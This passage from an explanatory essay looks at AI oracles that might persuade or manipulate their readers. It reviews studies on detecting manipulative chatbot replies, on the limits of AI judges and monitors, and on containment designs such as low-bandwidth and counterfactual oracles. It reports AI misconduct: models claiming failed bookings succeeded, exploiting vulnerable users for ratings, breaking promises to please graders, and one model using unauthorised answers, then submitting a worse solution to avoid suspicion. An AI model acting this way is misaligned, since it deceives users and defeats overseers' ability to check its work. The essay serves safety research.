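A warning may also work better if it points to the persuasive words. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half of them saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and described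 the aim it might serve. People with this help moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than people without it. One person who tried a prototype had sensed a push but could not say how it worked, and found the tags made it clearer.

The tags were accurate because they were based on the chatbot's own plans. Its instructions made it write a plan before each reply, naming the tactic and aim it would use. A real user would not have these plans. Smith and colleagues also did not test a group that saw only the opening notice or a group that saw tags in the wrong places, so the notice alone may have produced some of the 78%.

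The researchers also tried labelling replies without the plan. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand, and an AI classifier labelled the same replies from the text alone. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the two researchers' labels scored between 0.35 and 0.49 against each other. The classifier's labels scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against theirs, so they dropped it. If the people who designed the chatbot often disagree about which replies are manipulative, a classifier has no clear standard to meet.

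### Automatic checkers

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested AI checkers more thoroughly in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* They had four language models rewrite persuasive news passages, posts and arguments in several ways, then asked the same models to pick out the persuasive texts. They scored the checkers with F1, which is high only if a checker finds most of the persuasive texts and most of the texts it flags are persuasive. Scores rose by about 5% when the persuasion was made stronger and fell by about 20% when it was made "more subtle and harder to detect". Trained annotators confirmed on a sample that the rewritten texts were still persuasive, but nobody measured their effect on readers. The subtler texts may have been less persuasive, as the concealing chatbots were in the bookshop.

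In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) looked for "hidden intentions", covert patterns in a model's answers that could steer its users. They list ten kinds, including commercial promotion, emotional manipulation and deliberate vagueness. They set up small models to show one of these patterns whenever a certain subject came up and to answer normally otherwise. They then had AI judges sort the resulting 4,000 answers, half of which had a pattern.

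When the judges were told which pattern to look for, they did fairly well. GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the answers with a pattern and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. When it had only a general description of manipulation, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. Other judges had very different error rates. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% and wrongly flagged 3%, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% and wrongly flagged 66%. GPT-5.4, the newest judge tested, gave fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, since an answer could contain manipulation that the researchers had not put there.

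The test was also easier than real auditing. The patterns were obvious, each was confined to a single answer, and they appeared in half of the answers.

### False alarms when slanted answers are rare

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is slanted, and an auditor who doesn't know what kind of slant to expect has a judge read 100,000 answers. A hundred of these are slanted and 99,900 are not. If the judges made mistakes at the rates Srivastav and colleagues measured, the results would be roughly these:

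| Judge | Slanted answers caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48 | 3,000 | 1 in 63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 10,000 | 1 in 138 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 19,000 | 1 in 238 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98 | 66,000 | 1 in 674 |

Most of the judge's alarms are false because ordinary answers far outnumber slanted ones. If *p* is the share of answers that are slanted, *c* the share of those that the judge catches and *f* the share of ordinary answers that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are correct is *cp*/(*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For GPT-5.4 this is 0.00073/(0.00073 + 0.0999), or about 0.7%. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one ordinary answer in 1,400, but it flagged one in ten.

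Asking the judge again may not solve the problem, because a judge that mistakes honest enthusiasm for manipulation will probably do so every time it reads the same answer. Repeated readings would solve it if the judge's mistakes were random. In that case, if GPT-5.4 read every answer four times and the auditor kept only those it flagged each time, about 28 slanted answers and 10 ordinary ones would remain.

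The rarity of slanted answers matters much less if the auditor knows where to look. Suppose a system slants every answer about bridges and nothing else. GPT-5.4 would flag about 15 of 20 answers about bridges, compared with about 2 of 20 from an honest system. In 20 answers about medicine, it would flag about as many from either system. Srivastav and colleagues point out that covert patterns may appear only with certain phrasings or certain users, which makes it hard to guess where to look.

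The bookshop experiment shows how much an investigator can find with the right information. Salvi and colleagues used three language models to label the tactics in their chatbots' book descriptions, and the labels closely matched those of two human coders. The models had precise definitions and the catalogue's facts about every book, and the researchers knew which books were sponsored. Even the concealing chatbots wrote an average of 29 more words about sponsored books than about others. Hardly any customers noticed these chatbots' persuasion, but someone who could compare hundreds of conversations with the list of sponsored books could easily see it. An outside auditor would usually lack that list, although she could test likely candidates, such as the products of companies that pay the developer.

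### A second AI on the reader's side

Ordinary users can't compare hundreds of conversations, but they could have a second AI read each answer first and warn them about hidden persuasion. There is a good argument that this could work. If one system can predict which wording will make a new bridge sound most attractive, an equally capable system can recognise that the wording has that effect.

An answer may make a new bridge sound attractive because the bridge really is a good idea. The assistant receives only the answer the first system sent, not the other drafts it could have sent, so it can't easily tell a slanted answer from a justified one. It would do better over time if answers on many subjects kept favouring the same builder. It would do worst on questions it can't answer correctly itself, which are often the ones people most want help with.

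No one has shown that existing models can flag manipulative answers from the text alone. Srivastav and colleagues found that the reasoning one judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, wrote before its verdicts frequently justified treating manipulative answers as harmless. False alarms would also soon lead users to stop reading the warnings. Someone who asked GPT-5.4 ten questions a day, with one answer in 1,000 slanted, would get about one false warning a day and a correct one every four or five months. People who tried Smith and colleagues' prototype ignored a panel that listed every tactic because it gave them too much to read.

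An assistant could be more useful if it looked for missing facts instead of judging motives. In the earlier example, an answer quoted three of ten engineers' reports, all three unfavourable, and a councillor who trusted it became 77% sure that the bridge was failing. An assistant that found all ten reports would bring her back to 50% without having to decide whether anyone had manipulated her. This works only if the assistant has its own access to the evidence, and it doesn't counter the effect of the answer's tone. The councillor would also have to trust the assistant's selection of facts, and an assistant from the same developer as the AI that wrote the answer might share its slant.

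### Looking inside the model

The chatbot's written plan made it possible to tag its tactics accurately, which its text alone did not. This suggests that checkers should examine what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. For most leading systems, only the developer and people it gives access to can do that. The chatbot named its tactics before using them because its instructions required it, and few models will do the same.

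A model that praises questions only because praise earned high ratings may have no plan for an inspector to find. She would instead have to work out which internal patterns lead to unwanted influence. That requires reliable examples of such influence, which people already struggle to agree on. False alarms could also outnumber correct detections, because slanted answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are slanted. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity and wrongly flags one in 100 ordinary answers would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch at most 100 slanted answers.

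## Why a system asked a question would write persuasively

The bookshop's chatbots promoted certain books because researchers had told them to. A council that asks about a bridge has given no such instruction, and being able to slant an answer doesn't give a system a reason to do it. Four things could give it a reason. Someone other than the council may have told the system to persuade. Its training may have rewarded answers that convince people. It may earn reward when its predictions come true, which happens more often if people believe them. Or it may have aims of its own that go beyond the question. The fourth premise of the argument, that something leads the system to write such text, is true if any one of these holds.

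### Instructions from someone else

Chatbots often take instructions from someone besides the person who types the question. The company that runs a chatbot can add standing instructions that users never see. Whether a chatbot writes persuasively therefore depends heavily on whether its model refuses when told to persuade people.

In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested this for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They told leading models to persuade a simulated user, played by a second model, of one of 600 claims, which ranged from "cake is better than pie" to calls for kidnapping. A third model judged whether the leading models had tried. Every model argued for the harmless claims, and many also argued for the harmful ones. GPT-4o-mini tried to convince a user to attack strangers with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the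 more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in about 30% of cases on the most serious topics.

Six months later, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated their test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the most harmful claims. Gemini 3 Pro did so roughly 90% of the time, up from about 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rate fell to roughly 25% when the researchers had it reason longer before answering. Developers can evidently train models to refuse such requests, but they don't always do it.

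These refusals would do little to protect the council. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for claims that undermine human control, a category that includes "You should grant me root access to the system." A builder who pays for a chatbot that favours new bridges is making a much less alarming request. No human took part in the tests, so they measure only whether a model tries to persuade, but the bookshop case shows that models can succeed when they follow such instructions.

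### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Models also persuade without being told to, though how often depends on what counts as persuasion. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which five models answered everyday questions from Reddit, and had another model label the persuasive techniques in the replies. That model found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of the 372 replies people posted to the same questions.

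The list of techniques was so broad that almost any helpful reply would use at least one. It included encouragement, and the most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies. The models' use of framing, which means presenting information to stress its good or bad side, is more worrying. They used it in 34% of replies, while people used it in only about 5%. But models tend to write longer replies, which gives them more room for any technique, and Poungpeth and colleagues did not measure whether the framing changed anyone's mind. When a model had just a hidden goal, only 8.8% of its replies used a tactic from Google DeepMind's narrower list of manipulative tactics.

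A habit of persuading can also spread from one subject to others. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about a thousand persuasive arguments about harmless subjects, after removing deceptive ones. On FAR.AI's test, with the instruction to persuade taken out, the model argued for conspiracy theories in 23% of conversations before this training and 59% after. It argued for claims that undermine human control in 25% before and 33% after, while its rate for controversial claims barely changed.

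The researchers also adjusted the model's internal activity to give it a different personality, such as a sycophantic one that tells people what they want to hear, but this did not reliably make it more persuasive. These results come from one small model, so they show that such a spread can happen but provide little evidence of how common it is. Still, a company that trains a chatbot to sell its products honestly could end up with one that also pushes views on subjects the company never considered.

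### How ratings select persuasive answers

Training on human ratings can favour persuasive answers even if everyone involved wants only good ones. Suppose a model writes 100 equally accurate answers to the council's question, and the developer keeps the one that raters like best. Because the answers don't differ in accuracy, the ratings reflect other qualities, probably including how convincing the raters found each answer.

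Suppose a developer keeps the highest-rated of 100 answers, and the correlation between an answer's rating and its persuasiveness is 0.5. If both follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from their averages, an answer's expected persuasiveness is 0.5 times its rating. The highest of 100 random values from a bell curve is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer's expected persuasiveness is 0.5 × 2.51, or about 1.25 standard deviations above average. An answer at that level is more persuasive than about 89% of the others. This can happen even if the developer never intended it or measured persuasiveness.

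The size of the effect depends more on the correlation than on the number of answers. With 100 answers, the winner would be 1.25 standard deviations above average at a correlation of 0.5, but only 0.25 above at a correlation of 0.1. Choosing from 10,000 answers at a correlation of 0.5 would raise the 1.25 to only about 1.9.

How far this moves readers depends on how much the question lets the answers vary. If the answers differ only in the 200 pairs of synonyms considered earlier, one standard deviation is about 0.35 points on the 100-point opinion scale, and the winning answer gains about 0.4 points. If they also differ in the facts they stress, a standard deviation could be several points. Some of the gain may be harmless, since a clear answer gets better ratings than a muddled one and persuades more people for good reasons. But the rating doesn't show whether raters were responding to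 clarity or flattery.

Training repeats this selection many times. After each round the model writes more answers like the winners, and the next round chooses among those.

### Evidence from training on feedback

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in human evaluators. They trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and to argue for its answers. A second program, built to imitate human preferences, supplied the reward. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. Training raised the share of answers they approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were more believable afterwards.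 In a similar experiment with computer programs, training raised the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted from 29.6% to 47.9%.

A later check of the code makes this much weaker evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86–88% of cases. The program that supplied the reward was never given the story. Neither could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the model could earn more reward only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the code, the trained model chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

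They then gave both programs the full story and switched to a newer model. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They could afford to repair only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also do not doubt that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers, so the model had become more convincing. But the result mainly concerns questions where neither the model nor the source of its reward can identify the truth. How long an old bridge will last may well be one of them. When raters can check the answer, honesty may earn a higher reward.

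Micah Carroll, one of the critics, also helped lead an experiment with more disturbing results, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team trained small models on ratings from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chatbot. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking failed. Users gave poor ratings when they were told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

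The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying, but it learned to earn the same reward by talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Users would find this harder to notice than a false confirmation, which they discover when there is no ticket.

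In another setting, users asked for advice about temptations such as drugs or violence. Only 2% gave good ratings to a model that encouraged them to give in. The model learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves, and it encouraged them while giving the other 98% sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change. When the researchers had a similar model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so reading that reasoning would not have exposed a plan to win good ratings.

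The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers had deliberately made some of them exploitable. A case with real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it three days after release. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the influence of the main reward. The behaviour was too obvious to count as hidden persuasion, but a version that did it more mildly might have stayed in use for much longer.

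Other evidence suggests that the incentive is common. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI, found that those with the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their view of reality, got a higher share of positive ratings than conversations in general. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better answers. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in tasks such as selling products and attracting attention on social media. Small gains in success came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation.

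Researchers know less about the cause, which developers need to know to fix the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence is observational and often doesn't show whether the reward, the training algorithm or the combination of the two makes models more sycophantic.

### Models that learn to please their grader

A trained habit, such as praising every question, persuades only people who like it, but a model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards could adapt to each new situation. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, usually an automated process.

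Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3 model try to please their grader. OpenAI had saved these versions at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what its developers want behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The documents for a second copy reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

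| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing tasks | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what the documents had taught it about the grader. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on some coding tasks, though more clearly on some than on others. These versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and safety training may have changed the behaviour.

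Højmark and colleagues did not test persuasion, but a model with this tendency would presumably try to be convincing if it had evidence that its grader rewards answers people find convincing. If it had learned that the grader rewards balance, it would be balanced, at least where it expected the grader to look. The council would benefit from knowing whether its oracle's developers rewarded convincing answers or balanced ones.

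### Predictions that come true because people believe them

Even a reward for accuracy can favour persuasion. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an oracle that predicts a share's price one week ahead and earns reward if it is right. Anyone who hears the prediction will take it into account when trading. Their trades can make a prediction wrong that would otherwise have been right, but they can also make a prediction come true.

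Suppose the share costs £100 and the oracle predicts £120. Traders who trust the oracle buy the share until the price reaches £120, where there is no profit left. The price settles near £120, so the prediction comes true. A prediction of £80 could have worked just as well, with traders selling instead of buying. The oracle's reward doesn't depend on which of these prices would be better for anyone. But a forecast that nobody believes can't move the price, so convincing wording makes the oracle more accurate and increases its reward.

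Everitt and colleagues also describe an oracle that causes a company's bankruptcy by predicting it, because investors lose confidence. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of going bankrupt if the oracle predicts survival, and a 95% chance if it predicts bankruptcy. A prediction of survival would be right 90% of the time, and a prediction of bankruptcy 95%. An oracle that maximises accuracy would predict bankruptcy, and so ruin a company that would probably have survived. If a calmly worded prediction of bankruptcy raised the chance to only 85%, predicting survival would be more accurate. The oracle would then predict bankruptcy only if it could use more frightening words to raise the chance above 90%.

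More generally, let *a* be the chance of bankruptcy after a prediction of survival, and *b* the chance after a prediction of bankruptcy. Predicting bankruptcy is more likely to be correct when *b* > 1 − *a*. For a healthy company, with *a* at 1%, the prediction would have to make bankruptcy more than 99% likely, but for a struggling one, with *a* at 40%, more than 60% is enough. The incentive to steer events is therefore strongest when the outcome is already in doubt, which is also when people are especially likely to consult an oracle.

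To find such incentives, Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They then remove arrows that carry information the system has no use for. In the remaining diagram, a system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the system's reward. The oracle's answer affects the world, and the state of the world determines whether the answer was correct, so the oracle can have an incentive to influence the world. The theorem shows that this incentive exists for some set of probabilities, but not how strong it is in a real system.

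A system has an incentive to write persuasively only if its reward depends on what happens after people read its answer. In pre-training, a language model predicts text that somebody has already written, which its predictions can't change. That would change if a developer published a model's forecasts and rewarded those that came true. One proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, gives reward only when nobody reads the answer.

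Everitt and colleagues' argument is theoretical. The nearest experimental result comes from Williams and colleagues, whose simulated users sometimes asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the model's later messages higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The model was rewarded for ratings, not for correct predictions, and the researchers call the setting unrealistic. But training did produce a model that changed what its users did because the consequences raised its score.

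### Whether an oracle needs aims of its own

The oldest version of the worry assumes that the oracle has a goal beyond answering the question. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that goals are hard to keep out, because finding a good answer already means searching hard for it. Even a person who glances at a watch and says "7:30", seemingly without pursuing anything, once learned to turn their head, bought the watch and wanted to answer. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook all this when they imagine an AI that simply answers.

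An oracle's search for answers, he adds, would lead to further goals, such as improving its own code. In an extreme case described in LessWrong's entry on oracles, the oracle might conclude that it should turn all the matter outside its box into computers, because more computing power would help it answer. An oracle with less extreme plans would still have a reason to persuade its keepers to give it more machines or ask it easier questions.

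The argument is weakest where it moves from searching for an answer to having goals in the world. A chess program searches through millions of positions for good moves, but it doesn't search for ways to get a faster computer. Defenders of oracles propose a similar design for answering questions. The system would search its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and give its best guess. It would not model how that guess affects readers, so it could not choose words for their effects. Yudkowsky claims only that making an oracle behave as people imagine is a large technical problem, not that building one is impossible.

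The two sides disagree about whether an ordinary design would model the effects of its own answers. Some think engineers would have to add this modelling deliberately, since a predictor is simpler without it. Others reply that a good model of the world will include the system itself. If the system has to predict a share price, its model should include the fact that traders consult an oracle, and it will then have to estimate what the oracle will tell them. On this view, engineers would have to work to exclude these effects, and doing so would make the oracle less accurate on the questions where its answer matters most.

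Current developers are building systems that take their readers into account. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts. They also cite Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task. The model then chose its output for the impression it would make, submitting a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

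An oracle that never modelled its readers could still manipulate them if training on ratings had taught it to use persuasive phrases. The proposed design would stop an oracle from planning to influence its readers, but developers would still have to be careful about what they reward in training.

### Which of these require scheming

A scheming system pursues an aim of its own and hides it from the people in charge. Most of the ways a system could come to write persuasively do not require scheming.

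| Why the system persuades | Does it have to scheme? | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone instructed it | No | Yes, in many leading models |
| Ratings rewarded convincing answers | No | Yes, in experiments with simulated users, and as open flattery in ChatGPT |
| Believed predictions come true more often | No, since training could favour convincing forecasts without any plan | Not directly |
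| It has aims beyond the question | Yes, if it hides them | No clear case in which a model slanted its answers for a lasting aim of its own |

The late version of o3 is hard to place in this table. Højmark and colleagues distinguish between a model that seeks its grader's approval for its own sake and one that does so to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. Only the second would be scheming. Their test can't distinguish them, because both do what the grader rewards while a grader is present. They would behave differently once the grader lost its power over the model, because the schemer would then have no reason to please it.

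## What limiting the answer can and cannot prevent

A developer can remove a system's means of persuasion as well as its reasons to persuade. An oracle that can only output "repair", "replace" or "undetermined" about the bridge cannot choose an opening story or use slanted adjectives.

### Counting the possible answers

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. Choosing among the three short answers about the bridge carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A prose answer with 100 places where either of two wordings would do has 2¹⁰⁰ equally correct versions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so choosing one can carry up to 100 bits.

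A question's leeway is the range of answers that would pass as correct. It can't exceed the width of the output channel, and for simple arithmetic it is far smaller. But an answer passes whenever nobody can show that it is wrong. If the council won't know for thirty years whether it should have replaced the bridge, all three short answers would pass, and the oracle can use the full 1.6 bits.

A system has leeway over how it says something (synonyms, order and tone) and over what it says (facts, examples and recommendations). Leeway over what it says can move readers much further, even with far fewer options. If each synonym shifts readers by 0.05 points, as assumed earlier, the most persuasive of the 2¹⁰⁰ versions moves them only 2.5 points more than a random one. There are just 120 ways to quote three of ten engineers' reports, which is less than 7 bits, yet quoting three unfavourable ones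 moved a trusting councillor from 50% to 77% sure that the bridge was failing. The number of bits measures how many answers a system can choose from, but not how far any of them would move a reader. A limit on length could therefore remove most of the synonyms and still leave the three reports in place.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conceded in their 2012 paper that many short answers add up. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form over a million sequences, and a hundred of them carry as many bits as the prose answer. How much this matters depends on the questions. If the council asks separately about the bridge's width, cost and lifespan, the oracle can't easily combine its replies into a persuasive message. But an engineer who asks whether the first digit of the best blueprint is 1, then asks about the second digit, and so on, ends up with a blueprint written entirely by the oracle.

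They also conceded that even a bare answer can steer people by its content. A town that acts on the one-word answer "Replace" commits itself to years of building work, without any skilful wording. A one-bit answer would be enough to close a bank if a regulator had agreed to act on it.

### An oracle that picks from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke used the narrow channel to design what they call the low-bandwidth oracle. Its users first write a list of permitted answers, none of which could plausibly lead them to release it. One way to keep the list safe is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. The oracle picks an answer from the list, and the users read it, act on it and watch what happens. They then reward the oracle for that answer alone, which ends the episode.

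Suppose the list has ten companies, and the oracle has to pick the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If its pick finishes in place *r*, its reward is (10 − *r*)/9, which is 1 for first place, about 0.78 for third and 0 for last.

This design doesn't change the oracle's motive. The oracle would still choose a message that led to its release if the list contained one. Its reward also still depends on what happens after people read the answer, so it can gain by naming a company whose shares will rise because of the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

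An oracle's reward has to depend only on its current answer, because an oracle with a stake in later questions could give a series of replies that are each harmless but dangerous together. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose users trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 messages, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. They have judged each of the 32 messages safe, but the two halves can form any of 1,024 combinations. There is no problem if they can check the first half before asking for the second. But if they can check only the whole answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when people read it.

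Many questions have no obvious way to score the answer. For some of these, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest comparing the oracle's choice with a random one. Users who want to know which research project to fund can fund both the oracle's choice and a randomly picked project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. But a council can hardly build a second, randomly chosen bridge for comparison. It also can't get an explanation from this oracle, since a useful explanation is too long for the list.

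### An oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads it

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, sets no limit on length and removes the motive instead. It works in four steps.

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. A random process decides, with some small probability, whether to hide the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
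4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Let *F* be the quantity in question, *o* the oracle's forecast and *E* the erasure. *I*ᴇ equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

*R* = *I*ᴇ × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is highest on average when forecasters report what they really expect. A common choice is −(*F* − *o*)², which penalises the square of the error. The oracle does best by reporting the average value *F* would have if nobody read the forecast.

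The company that a forecast could bankrupt shows the difference this makes. Let *F* be 1 if it goes bankrupt and 0 if it survives. Suppose a forecast of 10% leaves the risk at 10%, but a forecast of 95% frightens investors so much that the risk becomes 95%. If nobody reads the forecast, the risk is 10% whatever it was. The average penalties are then as follows:

| Forecast | Penalty if people read it | Penalty if nobody reads it |
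|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.81 |

An oracle that is scored after people read its forecast does better by answering 95%, which ruins the company. The counterfactual oracle earns or loses reward only in the right-hand column, where nobody reads the forecast and 10% scores far better. More frightening words would change only what happens when people read the forecast, and in that case the reward is zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same conclusion by drawing two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. The reward depends only on the second copy, which the answer cannot influence, so the oracle has no incentive to steer events.

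The oracle's score depends only on the number it forecasts. Any prose around the forecast would not affect the score, so this reward would neither favour persuasive wording nor prevent it. A system that had already picked up persuasive habits from its training text could keep them.

### The price of an unread answer

The forecasts describe what would happen if nobody read them, so they can be wrong when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits perfectly for the cases where nobody saw the forecast, but it continued to make errors when people did. For example, it forecast 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, and after people saw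 the forecast, the company earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but the network's training did not reward that forecast.

The design also needs questions that a machine can score. "Will this treatment work?" is suitable only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. "What should we do about the bridge?" doesn't name anything to measure. The council could ask in what year engineers will have to close the bridge, but it might wait decades to score the answer, and after an erasure it would have to do without the warning. It couldn't ask a second oracle either, because the first might predict that and base its forecast on people having read the second one's answer.

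Safety depends on the automatic scorer. A commenter in *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion of the design, objects that it only replaces one hard problem with another. Its builders no longer need people whom a very capable system can't manipulate, but they do need a machine that such a system can't tamper with, and nobody may look at the answer to check. Another commenter worries that the oracle would learn slowly. If one answer in 100 is erased, it has to answer 100,000 questions to learn from the 1,000 whose answers are erased.

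Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the counterfactual oracle as a form of supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a system towards correct answers that somebody obtained independently. The oracle's training continues after release, on a random selection of real questions. The selection happens after the oracle answers, so it can't tell which answers will be used for training. The comparison also suggests that training the oracle first on past cases with known outcomes could remedy slow learning.

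Dai nevertheless says it is wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to claim that their designs are "both safe and useful." One problem he lists is that training may produce a system that aims at something other than accuracy on the current question but scores just as well. A system that aimed for accurate forecasts and one that aimed for a low recorded penalty would behave identically until the second found a way to alter the record.

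A comment under Dai's post raises a problem that careful engineering by one company wouldn't solve. Suppose two companies run counterfactual oracles, and each independently erases one answer in 100. When the first company erases a forecast, the public still sees the second company's forecast 99 times in 100. If both oracles have come to forecast a 95% risk that a firm will go bankrupt, the second oracle's forecast ruins the firm and makes the first oracle's hidden forecast accurate. Each oracle is therefore trained on outcomes that the other has influenced, even though it gains nothing from its own influence. The companies could avoid this by erasing their forecasts at the same times, which would require them to cooperate.

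### Answers that anyone can check

Another remedy is to accept long answers, but only ones that people can check without trusting the source. In *The NP genie* (2018), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a genie that answers only by pointing to evidence that would convince any competent person who examined it. The name comes from NP, a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find, as with sudoku. Aaronson allows the genie 1,000 characters of plain English and suggests asking it where the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 lies. A ship could search the location, and persuasive wording could not change whether the wreck was there.

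The mathematician or councillor who can check an answer this way has much less to fear from a false one, but silence is harder to interpret. Aaronson says that if the genie gave no evidence, people would learn that none existed, which is true if the genie always answers when it can. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* points out that silence from a real AI could mean either that there is no solution or that the AI failed to provide one.

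In a comment under Aaronson's post, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz objects that people are bad at checking answers. A plan that people expect to stop climate change may not work. Asking for a plan that will convince experts is close to asking for persuasion, so the remedy works best when the check is physical or mechanical and worst when the evidence is itself an argument. The genie could tell the council where to find a crack in the bridge, but deciding whether the crack justifies a new bridge takes judgement.

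Even a perfect check leaves a system some leeway, because a theorem can have many valid proofs. Paul Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, warns that a hostile system could supply a valid proof that also contained a harmful message. A commenter on the post called this leeway the "degrees of freedom besides correctness".

Christiano proposed a way to get a proof from a system without letting it choose which proof to give. People ask whether the system can find a proof one digit long, then two, and continue until it succeeds. They then ask whether it can find one of that length beginning with 0, and work out the rest digit by digit in the same way. Each time, a program checks the system's proof and tells people only whether it is valid, which takes one bit. The result is the shortest proof the system can find or, if it can find several of that length, the first in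 numerical order. This takes about two questions per bit, although Christiano says a cleverer version could extract a proof a trillion bits long with about 80.

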